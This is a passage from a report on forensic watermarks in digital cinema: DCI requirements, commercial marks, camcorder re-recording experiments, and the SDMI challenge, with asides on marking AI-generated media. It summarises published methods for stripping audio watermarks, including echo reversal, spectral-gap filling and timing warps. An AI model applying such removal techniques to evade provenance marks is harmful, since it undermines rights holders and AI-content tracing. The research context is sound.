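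DCI requires every five-minute segment to carry all 35 bits, and it allows a detector up to 30 minutes of recording to make a positive identification. A 30-minute recording contains the payload six times, and the location bits stay the same throughout, so a detector can simply add up their repetitions. The time stamp changes at least once during any half hour, so the detector has to allow for the change when it combines the time bits.

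The specification's section on marking sets no false-positive rate, but the payload itself can help expose false positives. Suppose a detector misread an unmarked camcorder copy and reported 35 random bits. Cinepedia puts the number of cinema screens in the world at about 150,000, so if each had one location number, 29% of random location numbers would match a real screen. If the copy appeared nine days after the film's release, only 1.3% of random time stamps would fall within those nine days. About one misreading in 265 would pass both tests, and playback records would rule out most of those, because the film must have been running on that screen in that quarter of an hour. An AI provider could check its marks against its own generation records in the same way if they carried a customer number and a time, but not if they only indicated that the content was made by AI.

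### One showing, from the key to the investigation

The studio encrypts a film once and sends the same files to every cinema. DCI requires this single version, so the studio cannot prepare a differently marked copy for each site. The distributor then makes a small file, called a key delivery message (KDM), for each media block. The KDM contains the decryption keys, the dates between which the film may play, and instructions about marking. Only the intended block can open the keys, so publishing a KDM would not help a pirate.

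The media block decrypts the film, decompresses the picture and marks both picture and sound as they play. DCI requires the block to mark the sound as early as possible after decryption, before the signal leaves the block. The film therefore never leaves the block both decrypted and unmarked, unless the owner has switched marking off. Physical tampering erases the keys. Staff also have little room to alter the time stamp by resetting the clock. The manufacturer sets the clock to within one second of universal time, and the cinema can adjust it by no more than six minutes in a calendar year, with each adjustment logged.

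Inserting a well-hidden mark in real time takes computing power. DCI was willing to consider having a vendor analyse the film beforehand and ship hints with it, which a generic inserter in the media block would use to place the mark. It suggested that these hints take up less than 2% of the compressed picture and sound, and wanted any such inserter to work with at least three independent marking systems.

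The block also logs when the film started and ended, which frames played, and whether marking was on for picture and for sound. It signs the records and links them so that nobody can alter or delete one unnoticed, and it stores at least 12 months of them.

If a camcorder copy turns up, the studio or the vendor runs a detector on it, away from the cinema. The investigator uses the location number to find the auditorium, then compares the time stamp with the log. Different vendors' detectors do not have to read each other's marks.

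The mark is valuable in this scheme largely because the hardware is sealed, so the person with the most to gain from an unmarked copy can't reach the film before it is marked. An AI company has similar control when it runs its model on its own servers, but loses it when it releases the model for download and users run the marking step on their own computers.

### "Control lightly/audit tightly"

DCI combines light control with tight audit to balance restricting cinemas against checking on them afterwards. The light control consists of encryption and a few agreed usage rules. A media block can play a film without connecting to an outside network, and no studio watches the show. The tight audit consists of logs, which a studio can inspect later to confirm that approved equipment played its film. DCI treats marks and logs as the two parts of forensics. It acknowledges that forensics do not prevent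 theft, but they help investigators reconstruct it and may deter people who know about them.

The rights owner can also turn marking off through the KDM. By default, a media block marks all encrypted picture and sound and never marks unencrypted files. ISDCF's *KDM Forensic Flags*, a registry page from an industry forum on digital cinema, lists three commands: no mark in the picture, no mark in the sound, and no mark in sound channels above a given number. One possible reason to turn marking off, according to Cinepedia, is that a director wants an untouched premiere. A more common reason is that some sound channels carry data, such as movement instructions for motion seats, which a mark would corrupt. In *Forensic Marking*, a forum thread for users of the film-packaging program DCP-o-matic, a contributor describes marking as the norm for encrypted films.

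The specification is not quite consistent about whether owners can leave sound unmarked. One rule requires all decrypted sound to carry a mark regardless of the exceptions. Taken literally, this would cancel the owner's power to leave sound unmarked. Cinepedia treats marking as optional for owners, and practice seems to follow that reading.

A camcorder recording may therefore have no readable mark because a pirate removed it, because the recording is too poor, or because the owner switched marking off for that showing. The log can show whether marking was off, but only if the studio already knows which cinema to ask.

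DCI released version 1.4 of the specification in July 2020, according to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*. The current edition, 1.5.0, loosens the audit a little. It no longer requires the software that runs an auditorium's shows to collect playback logs from the media block within 24 hours, according to ISDCF's (2026) notes from a May 2026 meeting where members reviewed the changes. Someone at the meeting asked whether DCI had considered the effect on tests that depend on collecting logs. None of the changes highlighted there concerned forensic marking.

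### What the mark must survive

DCI lists the kinds of processing that a mark must withstand, separately for picture and sound, but neither list mentions a camera or a microphone. The specification comes closest by requiring the sound mark to survive "any combination of captured channels" and by requiring the marks from several projectors aimed at one screen to meet the usual standards after they combine optically. Otherwise, it only implies camera capture by including some of the damage that capture does.

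| What happens in a cam | What DCI lists |
|---|---|
| Camera films from one side | Shifting, cropping and uneven scaling, but no perspective or rotation |
| Camera runs at a different frame rate | Conversion between the NTSC, PAL and SECAM television formats |
| Pirate compresses the copy | Compression, with no bit rate |
| Microphone picks up reflections | Echo, equalisation and band-pass filtering, with no levels |
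| Audience laughs and coughs | Added noise and overdubbing |
| Pirate records the hearing-assistance signal | Radio and infrared transmission inside the cinema |
| Someone changes the speed of the sound | Linear changes within 10%, and time scaling with constant pitch within 4% |

The sound list covers fairly well what happens to audio recorded in a room. The picture list more closely resembles a set of video-editing operations, such as letterboxing, noise reduction and swapped frames. The catch-all phrase "other transformations" could cover filming at an angle, but a vendor could argue that it does not.

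The two speed limits are the only numerical tolerances for damage in either list. A linear change works like playing a tape faster, so it also raises the pitch, by a little under two semitones at 10%. At 48,000 samples a second, a 10% change shifts the mark by 4,800 samples every second, a thousand times the drift that Tai and Mansour calculated from ordinary clock error in home equipment. The shift is so large that an investigator has to undo the change before looking for the mark.

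DCI gives no reason for the 4% limit, but European television may explain it. Broadcasters there often ran films at 25 frames a second instead of 24, which shortens the running time by exactly 4%. Software can restore the pitch afterwards.

DCI also asks for a mark that people can't notice. The picture mark has to be "visually transparent to the critical viewer" in butterfly tests, which put a marked picture next to a mirror image of the unmarked one so that any difference shows up at the join. Critical listeners must not hear the sound mark when they compare marked and unmarked versions. These requirements make it harder for a mark to survive everything on the lists, and Boeing complained about this kind of combination.

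DCI calls the listed items attacks, but most are robustness requirements. Two involve an opponent who targets the mark itself: overwriting, and collusion, in which a pirate combines several videos to remove the mark or create a different one. DCI does not state how many copies the mark must withstand, and a mark that survives a mixture of two camcorder recordings might not survive a mixture of ten. DCI sets no separate requirement for forgery, which fits a cinema's situation better than an AI provider's.

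The lists also lack the detail an engineer would need to pass or fail a mark. DCI does not specify how much noise, how low a bit rate or how strong an echo the mark has to survive, or in what share of recordings. It rarely states whether the mark has to survive several kinds of damage together, though a cam has most of them at once. Two products could both meet the lists and perform very differently in a real auditorium. A regulator who borrowed such a list for AI marks would have to add severity levels, success rates and a false-positive limit to make the test repeatable.

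### Who checks

A written requirement counts for more if somebody tests products against it, and at first nobody did. In *Why Certification?*, Karagosian (2006) wrote that manufacturers could easily call their equipment "DCI Compliant", because DCI had no way to approve or refute the claim. The phrase had come to mean little more than that a system used JPEG 2000 compression. He partly blamed the studios, because the specification lets each one decide how far to insist on it. Karagosian is a cinema technology consultant whose firm publishes Cinepedia, so the two sources share a point of view.

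DCI hired Germany's Fraunhofer Institute to write a test plan. The company CineCert finished it, and DCI announced its completion in October 2007, according to 3DCineCast's *DCI Announces Completion of its Compliance Test Plan for Digital Cinema Validation* (2007). The plan has procedures for each class of device, including projectors, servers and media blocks. When the plan came out, the cinema trade site Celluloid Junkie reported that DCI still had to choose the testing laboratories. Several agencies are now authorised to test, according to Cinepedia's *DCI and SMPTE*, and Keio University advertises a testing service on its *Digital cinema technology* page. A media block must also pass FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware.

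Studios enforce the results through the distributors' lists of trusted devices. A distributor makes keys only for equipment it trusts, so a cinema with an unapproved media block can't play encrypted films. This gives the studios strong control over whether the block contains a marking device. How well the mark survives a camcorder is a separate question, and DCI leaves much of it to private discussion. Candidate vendors are supposed to meet the studios one by one to discuss licensing terms and technical suitability. DCI allows several marking systems to qualify but reserves the right to require a single one later.

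Neither DCI nor the studios appears to have published survival results from this process. The studios may well have tested thoroughly, since they bear the loss if a mark fails, and kept the results quiet, as they had the printed dots. Outsiders can see what the studios asked for, but not how close any product came to meeting it.

### CineFence and NexGuard

The public claims about particular products come from the companies that sold them. Philips launched its mark, CineFence, in February 2006, and CDRinfo's *Philips Develops Anti-Piracy Solution for Digital Cinema* (2006) says it embeds the date, time and place in both picture and sound. Dolby built CineFence into its cinema servers in September 2007. According to an announcement reproduced in 3DCineCast's *Dolby Incorporates Philips Watermarking Technology For Digital Cinema* (2007), the mark stays detectable after someone films the screen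 and compresses the recording into formats such as DivX, and it complies fully with DCI's specification. DCI didn't announce the finished test plan until the following month, so the compliance claim can't have rested on a completed official test.

Philips had a sound technical reason for confidence about cameras. In a digital cinema scheme its researchers presented in 2003, the mark varied from frame to frame but not within a frame. Skewing or cropping the picture therefore doesn't affect alignment, because there is no spatial pattern to align. The drawback is that a mark with one value per frame has only about 206 values for each bit at the DCI rate, while a pattern spread over the pixels has millions.

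CineFence's main rival was NexGuard, which Thomson developed and the server makers Doremi and GDC adopted. The Engineer's *Making a mark* describes Thomson's product as "said to exceed" DCI's requirements for withstanding compression, but the DCI list contains no bit rate to exceed, so the comparison is hard to interpret. By 2010 Civolution owned the mark, and Sony licensed it for its own projectors and servers. Advanced Television's *Sony licenses Civolution NexGuard* (2010) repeats the claim that the mark can survive filming in a cinema followed by compression to low bit rates. None of these announcements gives a success rate, a camera position or a number of trials. They offer only indirect evidence, the best of which is that large equipment makers, which had to satisfy the studios, chose these marks.

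Civolution set up a formal check, with software it supplied, on equipment that used its mark. According to Digital Cinema Report, makers of servers and media blocks could confirm that marking was active and that the mark was correctly embedded in what the cinema projected. The check could catch a faulty installation that might otherwise go unnoticed until a pirated recording turned up with no readable mark. It did not measure how much of the mark a pirate's camera would capture.

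## Re-recording experiments in laboratories and auditoriums

Only a few research groups have played marked films, captured them again and published what their detectors could still read. *A sneak peek into the camcorder path* (Ben Zid, Baudry and colleagues, 2013) describes camcorder tests as tedious and routinely skipped. *A Phase-Based Audio Watermarking System Robust to Acoustic Path Propagation* (Arnold, Chen and colleagues, 2014) similarly reports that designers only occasionally test whether an audio mark survives being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

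### Finding a seat from the soundtrack

In the most detailed sound experiment, *Watermarked Movie Soundtrack Finds the Position of the Camcorder in a Theater* (2009), Nakashima, Tachibana and Babaguchi tried to work out where in the room a pirate had sat, which DCI does not require of a mark. A cinema plays the left, centre and right channels through separate loudspeakers, so they put a different pattern in each channel. A camcorder records all three mixed together, and each pattern arrives later the further its loudspeaker is from the microphone.

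The delay between one channel and another, counted in samples, is

delay = F·(d₁ − d₂)/v

where F is the sampling rate (44,100 a second), d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two loudspeakers, and v is the speed of sound (340 metres a second). If the microphone is 9 metres from the centre loudspeaker and 6 metres from the left one, the centre pattern arrives 389 samples late, or about 9 milliseconds. Every point with that same three-metre difference lies on one curve across the room. The third loudspeaker gives a second curve, and the microphone is where the two cross.

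The mark is a form of spread spectrum. The embedder makes a narrow band of frequencies slightly louder in one of two short, neighbouring frames of sound and slightly quieter in the other, in an order set by the secret sequence. The detector subtracts one frame from the other, which removes most of the film's sound because it barely changes from one frame to the next. The pattern repeats about every 0.23 seconds, so a half-hour recording contains roughly 7,750 copies. The software tries possible microphone positions and picks the one whose predicted delays best fit the correlation peaks from all the copies.

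Nakashima and colleagues ran their test in a round, 250-seat conference hall at Osaka University's medical school, though they describe it as an actual theatre. They set up three loudspeakers and 16 microphones and played 30-minute excerpts from five films, including *Saw* and *Pretty Woman*, to an empty room. The mean error across the 80 position estimates was 0.40 metres, about the width of a seat, with a standard deviation of 1.33 metres.

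The three worst estimates explain the large spread. All came from *Pretty Woman*, whose left and right channels were about 13 decibels quieter than the centre, leaving little sound in which to hide the mark. If those three account for nearly all the spread, each was off by about 7 metres and the other 77 by about 14 centimetres. The method is therefore very accurate when all the channels carry enough sound, but it can point to the wrong row when they don't.

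The better-known error of 0.44 metres appears to come from a simulation of the same hall, with the mark at a tenth of the strength used in the real recordings. To test whether listeners would notice the mark, the study had seventeen untrained volunteers rate marked excerpts of about 20 seconds against the originals, with deliberately degraded versions mixed in. They listened mostly over headphones, with the acoustics of an office or of the hall added by computer. In the simulated hall, they rated the sound excellent at strength 0.1 and good at 0.3. With the office acoustics, they could already hear a difference at 0.5. They were not played strength 1.0, which the real recordings used.

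The hall recordings show that the method works with a mark that might be audible, and the simulation suggests it would also work with a quieter one. There is little room to make the mark quieter still, because errors became large at strengths below 0.1. The simulation also used the background noise of an empty hall. In an earlier experiment, Nakashima and colleagues found that noise hardly affected accuracy, but they used a modified version of the system.

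The researchers had also not yet tested compressed recordings, although pirates compress nearly every camcorder copy. *Audio Watermarking Technique Could Locate Movie Pirates* (2009) mentions another open problem, attacks that make the system calculate the wrong position. A pirate could cause this error unintentionally. A soundtrack taken from a hearing-assistance socket doesn't contain the room's acoustic delays, and one recorded in a different seat from the video gives the microphone's position, however good the watermark is.

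### Simulating a room

Simulating a room is much cheaper than hiring a hall. Engineers play a test signal from a loudspeaker in a room, record it at a chosen spot and calculate the impulse response, which is the sound a microphone there would pick up from a single sharp click. Software can then apply the response to any marked soundtrack to add the room's echoes.

Nakashima and colleagues tested this shortcut by comparing simulated recordings with real ones. With the mark at full strength, the mean error was 0.41 metres in the simulation and 0.40 in the real recordings, with standard deviations of 1.26 and 1.33. The match is close, but they measured the responses in the same hall with the same equipment. The result shows that responses can replace repeated recordings in a room someone has already measured, but it is little evidence that they can do so in other rooms.

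Arnold, Baum and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating large scale acoustic path benchmarking*, built a test suite on the same principle to replace slow individual measurements. They checked it against real recordings and concluded that it was reliable. Tai and Mansour's detection rates also come from simulated rooms, but they built a working demonstration with consumer loudspeakers and microphones. Ten expert listeners could not tell the marked audio from the original.

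An impulse response describes one fixed loudspeaker and one fixed microphone, so it leaves out the movement of a handheld phone and any processing the phone applies, such as noise suppression. Del Galdo and Borsum (2011) designed a mark for mobile devices, and in *Audio watermarking for acoustic propagation in reverberant environments* they report that it withstands movement, competing sounds and echoes. For marks on AI-generated speech, which people are likely to re-record with phones, movement, competing sounds and phone processing matter more than cinema acoustics. The simulation method should be easy to apply to such speech, but a short clip doesn't allow half an hour of averaging. An eight-second clip would contain about 34 copies of Nakashima's pattern instead of 7,750.

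### Filming a marked screen

The picture experiment that comes closest to DCI's requirements tested a mark that NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and Mitsubishi Electric developed to survive filming. In *CRT再撮映像に耐性を有する電子透かし*, a paper on marks in video filmed off a cathode-ray screen, Nakamura, Goshi and colleagues (2006) used an ordinary consumer camera. They made the pattern coarse and held it for a relatively long time. Their detector read the mark in real time without the original video.

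CDRinfo's *NHK and Mitsubishi Develops Digital Watermarking Technology to Prevent Movie Piracy* (2007) presents the technology as a tool for cinemas. In *Digital Watermark Surviving After Re-shooting the Images Displayed on a Screen*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues describe how it handles misalignment. The embedder adds two signals alongside the mark, one to help the detector align with the video in time and the other to help it align with the picture. All three cover blocks of many pixels, and a hardware unit inserts them into high-definition video as it plays.

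Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Survivability of Digital Watermarking against Re-shooting Screen and Video Compression*, then read 35 bits from five minutes of filmed and compressed video, the payload and duration DCI asks for. They report that neither the bit rate nor the type of screen made a difference. This is good evidence that a blind detector can reach DCI's rate after a camera has filmed the screen, but much weaker evidence about reliability, because the published summary doesn't give the number of trials, the camera angle or the range of bit rates.

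*Robust Digital Watermarking in Videos Based on Geometric Transformations* (Schaber, Kopf and colleagues, 2010) compared several kinds of mark under the same conditions. Each mark carried one bit per shot, and each detector could use the original film. The paper's own method writes a 1 by making one tiny change to a whole shot, such as rotating it by half a degree or shifting it by four pixels, and writes a 0 by leaving the shot alone. Viewers don't notice the change because it starts and ends at a cut. The detector uses unmarked shots to measure the camera's distortion, reverses it, and then looks for the extra rotation or shift in the marked shots.

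Schaber and colleagues chose three rival methods from the literature. One brightens a whole shot, one changes the contrast of small blocks, and one alters the coarsest features of the picture. They halved the picture's resolution, rotated it, brightened it, added noise, blurred it and cropped it. They also filmed it with a standard-definition and a high-definition camcorder at a slight angle, once with the whole screen in view and once zoomed in.

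| Method | Simulated damage | Filmed with a camcorder |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening a shot | No errors after scaling, rotation, noise or blur; slightly worse after brightening or cropping | Slightly worse, partly because the camera adjusted its exposure |
| Contrast of small blocks | Good, except after brightening | Several errors |
| Coarsest picture features | Good, except after brightening | Several errors |
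| Rotating or shifting a shot | Read in all cases | Read in all cases |
| Zooming into a shot | Many errors after blurring | Many errors, though the mark was recoverable |

Both methods that struggled with the camcorder had also struggled when the software merely brightened the picture. Geometric distortion caused less trouble, presumably because the detector could use the original to undo it. This suggests that changes in brightness remain a problem for a studio even after it has aligned the copy perfectly.

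The comparison is especially relevant to cinema because the brightening method came from the Philips researchers whose 2003 scheme changed the brightness of whole frames. Schaber and colleagues tested a simplified version, with one brightness change for a whole shot. It performed reasonably well, but viewers could see the change in two static shots. The study is an independent test of the idea Philips promoted, though not of CineFence itself.

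The claim that the rotating and shifting marks were "read in all cases" has limited support, because the main evaluation used only two videos. If one film, two cameras and two zoom settings produced four recordings, reading the mark in all four would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about one half. Shot length also limits the payload. DCI's required rate is one bit every 8.6 seconds, so a film whose shots average longer than that would fall short. If every other shot served as an unmarked reference, shots would have to average 4.3 seconds or less.

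### Brightness and flicker

*A Video Dataset for an Efficient Camcording Attack Evaluation*, by Kerbiche, Ben Jabra and colleagues, describes how Ben Zid and colleagues studied brightness on its own. They showed test images on a 24-inch monitor and a home-cinema projector and filmed both with one Sony camcorder. They examined how evenly the camera recorded brightness across the frame, how recorded brightness related to displayed brightness, and how it settled after a sudden change. The last effect could weaken a watermark that encodes a bit by brightening a shot, because a camera that readjusts after each cut may undo part of the brightening.

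Flicker also causes errors. A screen's backlight or a projector switches many times a second, and a camera that takes 25 or 30 pictures a second samples this too slowly, so dark and bright stripes roll through the copy. The apparent flicker frequency is the difference between the light's frequency and the nearest multiple of the camera's frame rate. A backlight running at 240.06 cycles a second appears to flicker about ten times a second when filmed at 50 frames a second, but only once in a little over three seconds when filmed at 29.97. A mark that changes slowly over time could easily be confused with this slow flicker.

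The stripes follow a regular wave, so a detector can estimate and subtract them. Baudry, Chupeau and colleagues worked on this at Technicolor, a film-services company that also read marks in pirate copies, and described their work in *Modeling the flicker effect in camcorded videos to improve watermark robustness* (2014). Doërr's slides on the same research, *Passive Forensic Analysis for Anti Piracy*, show detection scores for 32 payloads before and after the correction but give no failure rate.

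The stripes can also help identify the pirate's equipment. The number of stripes in a frame equals the backlight's frequency multiplied by the time the camera takes to read out one frame. With seven screens and four camcorders, the Technicolor researchers matched 22 of 28 recordings to the right pair. The errors came from pairs with nearly the same product of frequency and readout time. *Flicker Forensics for Camcorder Piracy* (Hajj-Ahmad, Baudry and colleagues, 2017) develops the theory behind this. The method applies to people who film a television or computer screen, and an investigator would need the suspect's devices.

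Technicolor's researchers also used pirates' own recordings. In 2012 they built software to tell whether a cam came from a film print or a digital projector, because the two carried different marks and running both detectors took time. The software checked for uneven screen lighting, vertical wobble and flicker. They tuned it on cams made under controlled conditions, then tested it on 61 real ones and found that it classified more than 80% correctly. With so few cams, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

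Doërr's slides describe a larger test that separated 113 real cams of digital projections from 103 copies of DVDs. The researchers cut the films into about 1,800 extracts and trained the software on 90% of them. If extracts from the same film fell on both sides of that split, the test was easier than it looks. None of these experiments measured how often a detector could read the mark in a real cam, although they used the recordings needed to do so.

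### Locating a camera without a mark

The shape of the filmed picture can reveal the camera's position even if the film carries no mark. Suppose a pirate sits 10 metres from a screen 8 metres wide, 3 metres left of centre, and aims at the middle. The left edge of the screen will look about a quarter taller than the right edge. An investigator who has the original can measure this distortion and use it to work out where the pirate sat. In *Image and video fingerprinting*, Lefebvre, Chupeau and colleagues (2009) list finding the capture location among the forensic uses of fingerprints.

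*A brand new application of visual-audio fingerprints* (2018) reports a test of this idea in a theatre, using both picture and sound. The mean errors along the three dimensions of the room were 38, 22 and 11 centimetres. Kerbiche and colleagues cite a 2010 method by Min-Jeong Lee and colleagues that does use a mark in the picture, which helps the detector measure the distortion without the original. Its errors were 34, 10 and 50 centimetres. The rooms and recording conditions differed, so the figures can't show which method is better, but they give no sign that a mark improves accuracy.

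An investigator still needs a mark to identify the auditorium, and can't work out the seat number from the camera angle without knowing which auditorium it was. The seat number is also useful only if a ticketing system or security camera can connect it to a person.

Methods based on the picture fail if the pirate straightens the image before uploading it, which many would do just to make it watchable. Nakashima's sound method still works in that case, but it fails if the soundtrack comes from elsewhere. An investigator would want to use both methods, and if their results differed, that would suggest the pirate had combined two recordings.

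Garboan, Mitrea and Preteux worked with the French cinematography authority to test how well fingerprints identify a film from a camcorder recording. *Camcorder recording robust video fingerprinting* (2012) reports a false-alarm probability of 0.36%, a missed-detection probability of 0.009% and a recall of 72%. Under the usual definitions, a recall of 72% means that 28% of true matches were missed, so the last two figures must measure different things. Recall is the safer guide to how much the method would miss.

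### Monitors, tripods and old phones

Researchers have mostly tested picture watermarks at a desk rather than in a cinema. Kerbiche and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and found that researchers usually filmed one screen with one camera in one position. In 2010, Choi and colleagues put a Sony camcorder on a tripod 2.5 metres from a 24-inch Dell monitor and compressed the recordings to 1,000 and 500 kilobits a second. Li and colleagues used much the same arrangement in 2015, at 2 metres. Another group did not report its camera, its screen, or how much it had rotated and cropped the picture.

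A monitor on a desk is easier to record cleanly than a cinema screen. It is several times brighter, so the camera adds less noise. A 24-inch monitor at 2.5 metres fills only about 12 degrees of the camera's view, while an 8-metre screen fills more than 40 degrees from the middle of a small cinema. Recording from a side seat in the cinema therefore causes worse perspective distortion.

Kerbiche and colleagues borrowed the 224-seat Utopia cinema in Toulouse for two hours and filmed with five devices: a Panasonic camcorder, a Canon still camera, a webcam, a Samsung Galaxy Note 2 and an iPhone 4s. They placed some at the sides, some in front of the screen and one in the projection room, because staff told them that most camcorder copies were made there. They filmed five clips from nine placements, with four versions of each clip (one unmarked and three with different marks), for a total of 180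 recordings. They conclude that real recordings test robustness better than simulators do, because the devices and conditions vary more.

The collection's clips last only 12 to 20 seconds, which limits what it can show about cinema marks. At DCI's rate, the longest clip would carry just over two bits. The collection suits dense marks, so it is more relevant to short online videos than to feature films. One of the three marks stores its message in the least significant bits of the pixels, which almost any re-recording changes, so a poor result for that mark would be weak evidence about better designs.

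Simulators offer an alternative to re-recording for pictures, as they do for sound. The University of Mannheim group behind Schaber's comparison released CamMark, a program that imitates perspective, lens distortion, mixed frames, exposure changes and a shaking hand. It lets a designer run thousands of tests under identical conditions, which nobody can do in a cinema. Kerbiche and colleagues found its output comparable to real camcorder copies but thought it still fell short of a real capture. CamMark's developers planned to add the characteristics of different displays.

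Researchers have used phones in these tests for some time, but mostly old ones. In *SFPSS-based Video Watermarking Scheme for Real-time Detection on Camera Phones*, Nakamura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2008) used the phone itself to detect a watermark as the user pointed it at a video. The user cooperates in this case, because they want the information the mark leads to and will hold the phone steady until it works. In 2014 Asikuzzaman and colleagues filmed a monitor with an iPhone 4S, the same model Kerbiche and colleagues took to Toulouse four years later.

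Newer phones have better lenses and sensors, which can capture more of a faint pattern. But they also merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges before saving a video, and this could remove a faint pattern because it looks a lot like noise. None of these experiments covers such processing, and none reports using an OLED television or one of the LED walls that have replaced projectors in some cinemas. The old results are therefore better evidence for the basic physics, such as the need for coarse patterns and careful alignment, than for how often a pattern would survive re-recording today.

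The set-ups were also cooperative in that the researchers knew the key, the film and the marking method, and nobody tried to remove the mark. Many researchers were testing their own designs, and Schaber and colleagues had to implement and tune the rival methods themselves. A studio's investigator has some of these advantages, but a platform looking for AI marks does not know which AI system made a clip, or whether any did.

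### The Japanese attempt at a common test

Designers could compare their results more easily if they all ran the same test. Japan's Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE) published a short protocol for this, known as the IHC (information hiding) criteria. *Watermark Criteria for Videos* names five clips from a standard set of high-definition test sequences. Designers embed 16 bits in each 15-second clip and compress it to less than a hundredth of its original size, or under 12 megabits a second. They must then recover every bit after decoding the clip and converting it to an analog signal and back. The detector may not use any additional information.

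The designer also compresses the unmarked clip in the same way and calculates the difference between the two versions to measure how much the mark harms the picture. The criteria don't set a minimum quality, so they can be used to rank designers on this point but not to fail them.

This is more precise than DCI's list in several respects. It specifies the material, the payload, the bit rate and the required success, so two laboratories should get the same result. It also requires just over one bit a second, about nine times DCI's data rate, on clips closer in length to AI-generated video.

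The protocol's weakness is its analog step, which lets designers take the signal from a video device's analog output. No camera has to film anything, so the picture arrives without the perspective, glare, mixed frames and exposure changes that made filming the hardest of Schaber's tests. The compression is also gentle compared with that of Choi and colleagues, who used between one twelfth and one twenty-fourth of the permitted bit rate. The protocol also includes no unmarked clips for measuring false positives. A mark could pass by surviving compression and still disappear when someone films the screen.

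## Audio copy control and its circumvention, from SDMI to Cinavia

Nobody in the re-recording experiments tried to remove the mark. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, was choosing a copy-control mark for players and recorders. It invited the public to try to remove the candidate marks and offered cash to anyone who could defeat one.

The detector for a copy-control mark is in the user's own device, so the user can experiment with it, look for a way round it or buy a device without one. The history of copy control therefore shows what happens when those who rely on a detector don't control it.

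### The SDMI challenge

The fullest account is *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, most of them at Princeton and Rice universities. As they understood the SDMI plan, a protected song would carry a robust watermark that survives compression, and probably a fragile one that compression damages. People compressed songs to share them online, so a device that found the robust mark but a damaged fragile one would refuse to load the song.

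The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October and covered six technologies, four of them watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips: a song without the mark, the same song with the mark, and a different marked song. Contestants had to make the mark in the third clip undetectable without harming the sound. They received no description of the mark and no software, but they could use an online checker to see whether an attempt had succeeded. The prize was $10,000 per technology, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000).

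Craver and colleagues defeated all four watermarks, and SDMI's checkers confirmed each success by email. For one mark, they measured the difference between marked and unmarked copies of the same song, then reversed that difference in a second marked song. This worked before they understood the mark. When they studied it, they found pairs of faint echoes, each less than two thousandths of a second behind the music, whose delays changed 50 times a second in a repeating pattern. They then searched patents and found the same method in one granted to a company that had since become part of Verance, a supplier of audio watermarks.

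The other three marks took less analysis. One left narrow gaps in the frequency spectrum, and the team filled them with random values. Another relied on short bursts near a single frequency, which a filter or a slight change of pitch defeated. The team broke the last by stretching and squeezing the song's timing by no more than about 0.6 milliseconds, using a routine they had originally written to undo a distortion in the echo-based mark. This presumably worked because the detector's pattern no longer lined up with the recording.

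The contest was in some ways harder than real piracy, because a pirate would own a player containing the detector and could work on it for years. But SDMI gave contestants a matching pair of marked and unmarked recordings, which a pirate would have only if a label had released the same recording without the mark.

The two technologies that were not watermarks were meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs. One added a short, quiet track to each disc. Craver and colleagues found that this track carried only 16 bits of information, so there were 65,536 possible tracks, and all of them would fit on one CD. They could not confirm that this was the complete scheme because SDMI's checker for it never worked. They did not analyze the other technology because SDMI supplied no music to study.

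### What the organisers accepted

SDMI received 447 submissions. In October, the online magazine *Salon* reported that, according to insiders, contestants had broken all six technologies, but SDMI told BetaNews that it did not yet know whether they had. HITS Daily Double, a music-industry news site, reported that SDMI ultimately accepted only two submissions, both against the same technology, and paid $5,000 for each. The article mentions five technologies instead of six and reports that all five remained under consideration.

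A separate group also reported defeating all four watermarks, according to an announcement reproduced by Webster (2001) on *JulienStern.org*. The group described two attacks as "random" and one as "surgical", so it did not always need to understand a mark to defeat it.

SDMI's conditions probably explain part of the gap between two successes and eight. Entrants had to remove the mark without damaging the sound, which trained listeners, known as golden ears, judged after the contest. Craver and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether their attacks met that standard, but both of their attacks on the single-frequency mark passed the listening test, and they were confident that they could have refined the others with more marked music. They also turned down the prize, because winners had to sign away the right to discuss their findings. If SDMI counted only entrants who accepted its terms,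 it left out successful entrants.

SDMI had an interest in a low count, since it still had to choose one of these technologies, and researchers had an interest in a high one. The checkers' emails are the best evidence because SDMI ran the checkers itself. The number of failed submissions is also irrelevant for a mark of this kind, because one person who makes a clean copy of a song can share it, and nobody else has to remove the mark.

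### The legal threat

Craver and colleagues submitted their paper to a workshop on information hiding, to be held in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a senior executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who led the team. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that publication would break the contest's online agreement. He warned that it could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that restricts the circumvention of copy protection. He asked Felten to withdraw the paper and ensure that the workshop's copies were destroyed.

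Oppenheim's main reason was that Verance's mark was already in commercial use, on DVD-Audio music discs and in the first generation of SDMI products. He wrote that any information that helped people remove it "would seriously jeopardize the technology and the content it protects". He copied the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair, and the chair's commanding officer at the Naval Research Laboratory.

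The team withdrew the paper. In a statement read at the workshop, Felten (2001) said that the RIAA, SDMI and Verance had threatened to sue the researchers, the workshop's organisers and all their employers. Oppenheim then announced that SDMI had never intended to sue the researchers, a claim that eWeek's *Sound and Fury* called hard to believe after such a letter. The researchers asked a court to rule that they could publish. In June, RIAA and SDMI (2001) told the judge that they had repeatedly said in public that they would not sue.

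Scott Craver presented the paper at a security conference in Washington that August, and Felten called this a partial victory, IT World Canada reported. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the researchers' case in November. According to *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), a release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the researchers chose not to appeal because the government had stated in a court filing that scientists who study such technologies are not subject to the DMCA.

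The threat delayed the paper by about four months. It also suggests how much the mark's owners thought they relied on secrecy. Engineers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Craver and colleagues thought this applied especially to Verance's mark, since anyone could read the patent. If a workshop paper could endanger discs already on sale, the mark had little protection beyond people not knowing how it worked.

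### Cinavia's two marks

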